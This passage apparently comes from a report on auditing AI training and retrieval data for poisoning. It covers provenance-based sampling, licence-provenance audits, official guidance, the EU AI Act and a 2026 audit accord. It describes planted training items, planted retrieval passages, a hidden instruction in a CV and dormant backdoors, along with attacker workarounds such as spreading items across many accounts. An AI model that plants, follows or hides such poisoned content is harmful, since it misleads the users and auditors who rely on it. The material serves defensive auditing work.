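An auditor can read far fewer items if there is a record of how each one arrived. Suppose all 250 planted items came through a web form that supplied 50,000 of the ten million. Planted items then make up 0.5% of that group, so a random sample of 598 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor won't know in advance which path the attacker used, but sampling 598 items from each of ten outside paths means reading about 6,000, a twentieth of the 120,000 needed without the record.

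Grouping items by account can reduce the work further. If one account supplied all 250 items and nothing else, a reviewer who reads one item from every account will see a planted one. An attacker can avoid this by opening 250 accounts, though the items would still share a write path. Once a reviewer recognises one planted item, they can search for others by its account, date and wording.

An auditor can use the assistant's own search to choose which passages in a retrieval corpus to check. Planted passages have to rank near the top for the question they target, so the auditor could list 200 questions on which a wrong answer would be harmful and check who wrote the top five passages for each. That means reading 1,000 passages, however large the corpus is. This would find the planted passages about refunds if the refund limit is on the list and the auditor words the question much as the attacker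 expected. It won't find passages aimed at a question the auditor didn't think of.

All of these methods depend on records of origin, and audits of public datasets have found that such records are often missing or wrong.

### What audits of public datasets have found

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. Annotators compared the licence each dataset's creators had chosen with the licences listed on three websites. They sorted the licences into those that allow commercial use, only non-commercial use or only academic use.

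| Website | Listings with no licence | Listings in the right category | Listings that were too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The columns overlap because an empty listing is in the right category if the authors chose no licence, but counts as too permissive if they restricted use. About two thirds of GitHub's 544 overly permissive listings were empty. Many of the other errors arose because contributors mistook a project's code licence for its data licence. The annotators searched the original papers and repositories but still found no licence for 31% of the datasets.

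The text's origins were harder to recover, because the original sources are often unknown after several rounds of repackaging. Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to trace them, but 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that the datasets' makers hadn't identified.

The audit also recorded each dataset's creators, which were mostly universities and company laboratories. But Mahari and colleagues warn that these creators often only downloaded and compiled text that other people had written. An auditor who traces an item to the "creator" field may therefore have found only the organisation that compiled the dataset. Mahari and colleagues also observe that most developers seem to assume they are the sole owners of their datasets.

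A dataset from a well-known organisation doesn't necessarily have better licensing records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets and models labelled with permissive licences, which allow nearly unrestricted reuse but require anyone who passes the material on to include the licence text and a copyright notice. Among the datasets, 96.5% lacked the licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice. Among items from major organisations on Hugging Face, 1.5% had both.

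A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among chains whose dataset had none, 88.8% had a model with a definite licence. As with the refund line on the company wiki, the material was labelled more favourably simply because it had moved. For example, 1,656 applications use the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has a permissive licence although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have none.

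The most influential 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its data lacked. This supports reviewing by source, since checking a few heavily used datasets would settle most of the cases. An attacker, however, would have no reason to concentrate faults in this way. The study could also cover only models that declare their training data, 7.1% of those on Hugging Face.

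Training data for music models is also poorly documented. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), 43 of 105 table entries describe their training data only with a single code that covers undisclosed, in-house and web-collected data. The term "in-house" identifies who holds the recordings but not who made them.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its developers chose task datasets from Hugging Face by filtering the Data Provenance Initiative's audit records for English text or code that was openly licensed, was not generated by a model, and came only from recognised public-domain sources. The filter can exclude a whole category of unknown authors without anyone reading the text, but it is only as accurate as the records.

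These audits mostly examined legal paperwork, and none searched for planted content. A licence sets out what people may do with a text, so a poisoned dataset can be properly licensed. The findings matter here because an auditor tracing an item to its author starts from the same records.

Researchers have tended to study data provenance and data security separately. Hohensinner and colleagues leave data security and data quality out of their survey of provenance. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security, excludes general reviews of provenance and lists provenance as a direction for future research.

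### Official guidance and law

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the most detailed official guidance on the subject. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The first of its ten recommended practices is to use authoritative sources where possible, and to log where data came from and how it moved through the system in a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite. Another is for anyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision. Most of the others, such as encryption, access controls and certified storage, protect data that the organisation already holds.

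The guidance attributes the poisoning of web-scale datasets to their curators' lack of control over the data. That explanation fits expired domains, but it could suggest that data a company fully controls, such as its ticket archive, is safe. Other passages avoid this implication. The guidance defines "data consumers" as technical staff who use data they didn't produce or annotate, which would include engineers who train a model on their own company's tickets. It also calls for renewed checks whenever user feedback enters a model, and for that feedback to meet the same security standards as training data.

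Some of the advice is of less use for an audit of authorship:

- The practice on deletion covers erasing drives before an organisation reuses or discards them. It doesn't cover copies of a post that its author has deleted.
- An AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. This carries secrecy labels through a model, but the ten practices include no matching rule for trust.
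- Adding clean data is supposed to outnumber a small quantity of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues later found that a hundred times as much clean data made little difference.
- Abrupt changes in a model's performance are supposed to suggest an attack, and gradual ones a natural shift in the data. A backdoor may cause no change at all until its trigger appears.

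NIST AI 100-2, a 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning, sorts attacks partly by what the attacker can control, including part of the training data or the documents and web pages that a model reads while in use. An auditor could use these categories when listing write paths, although the document does not provide an audit procedure.

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 10, developers' practices for managing training, validation and testing data must cover how the data was collected and where it came from. A developer might try to meet the requirement on origin by naming a vendor, which would leave the data's authors unknown. The datasets must also be as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

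A system that scores job applicants' CVs would normally count as high-risk, while the router company's support assistant probably wouldn't. Article 10 would cover the old CVs used to train the scoring system. Article 15 would cover a new CV with a hidden instruction, because the finished system reads it without training on it.

Neither article binds developers yet. The EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

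### The outside audits that six US companies have agreed to

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

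None of the five commitments mentions data. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord's internal controls concern models' capabilities and alignment and are meant to keep models from hacking. The accord describes outside evaluation only in broad terms and has no announced means of enforcement. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline.

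An auditor could still ask who wrote a company's training data, ratings and test questions, but the commitments don't require it. The omission could affect even an audit limited to models, because auditors may rely on the company's test scores to judge what a model can do. If they don't check the reference answers used to calculate those scores, any errors in the answers will carry over into the audit.
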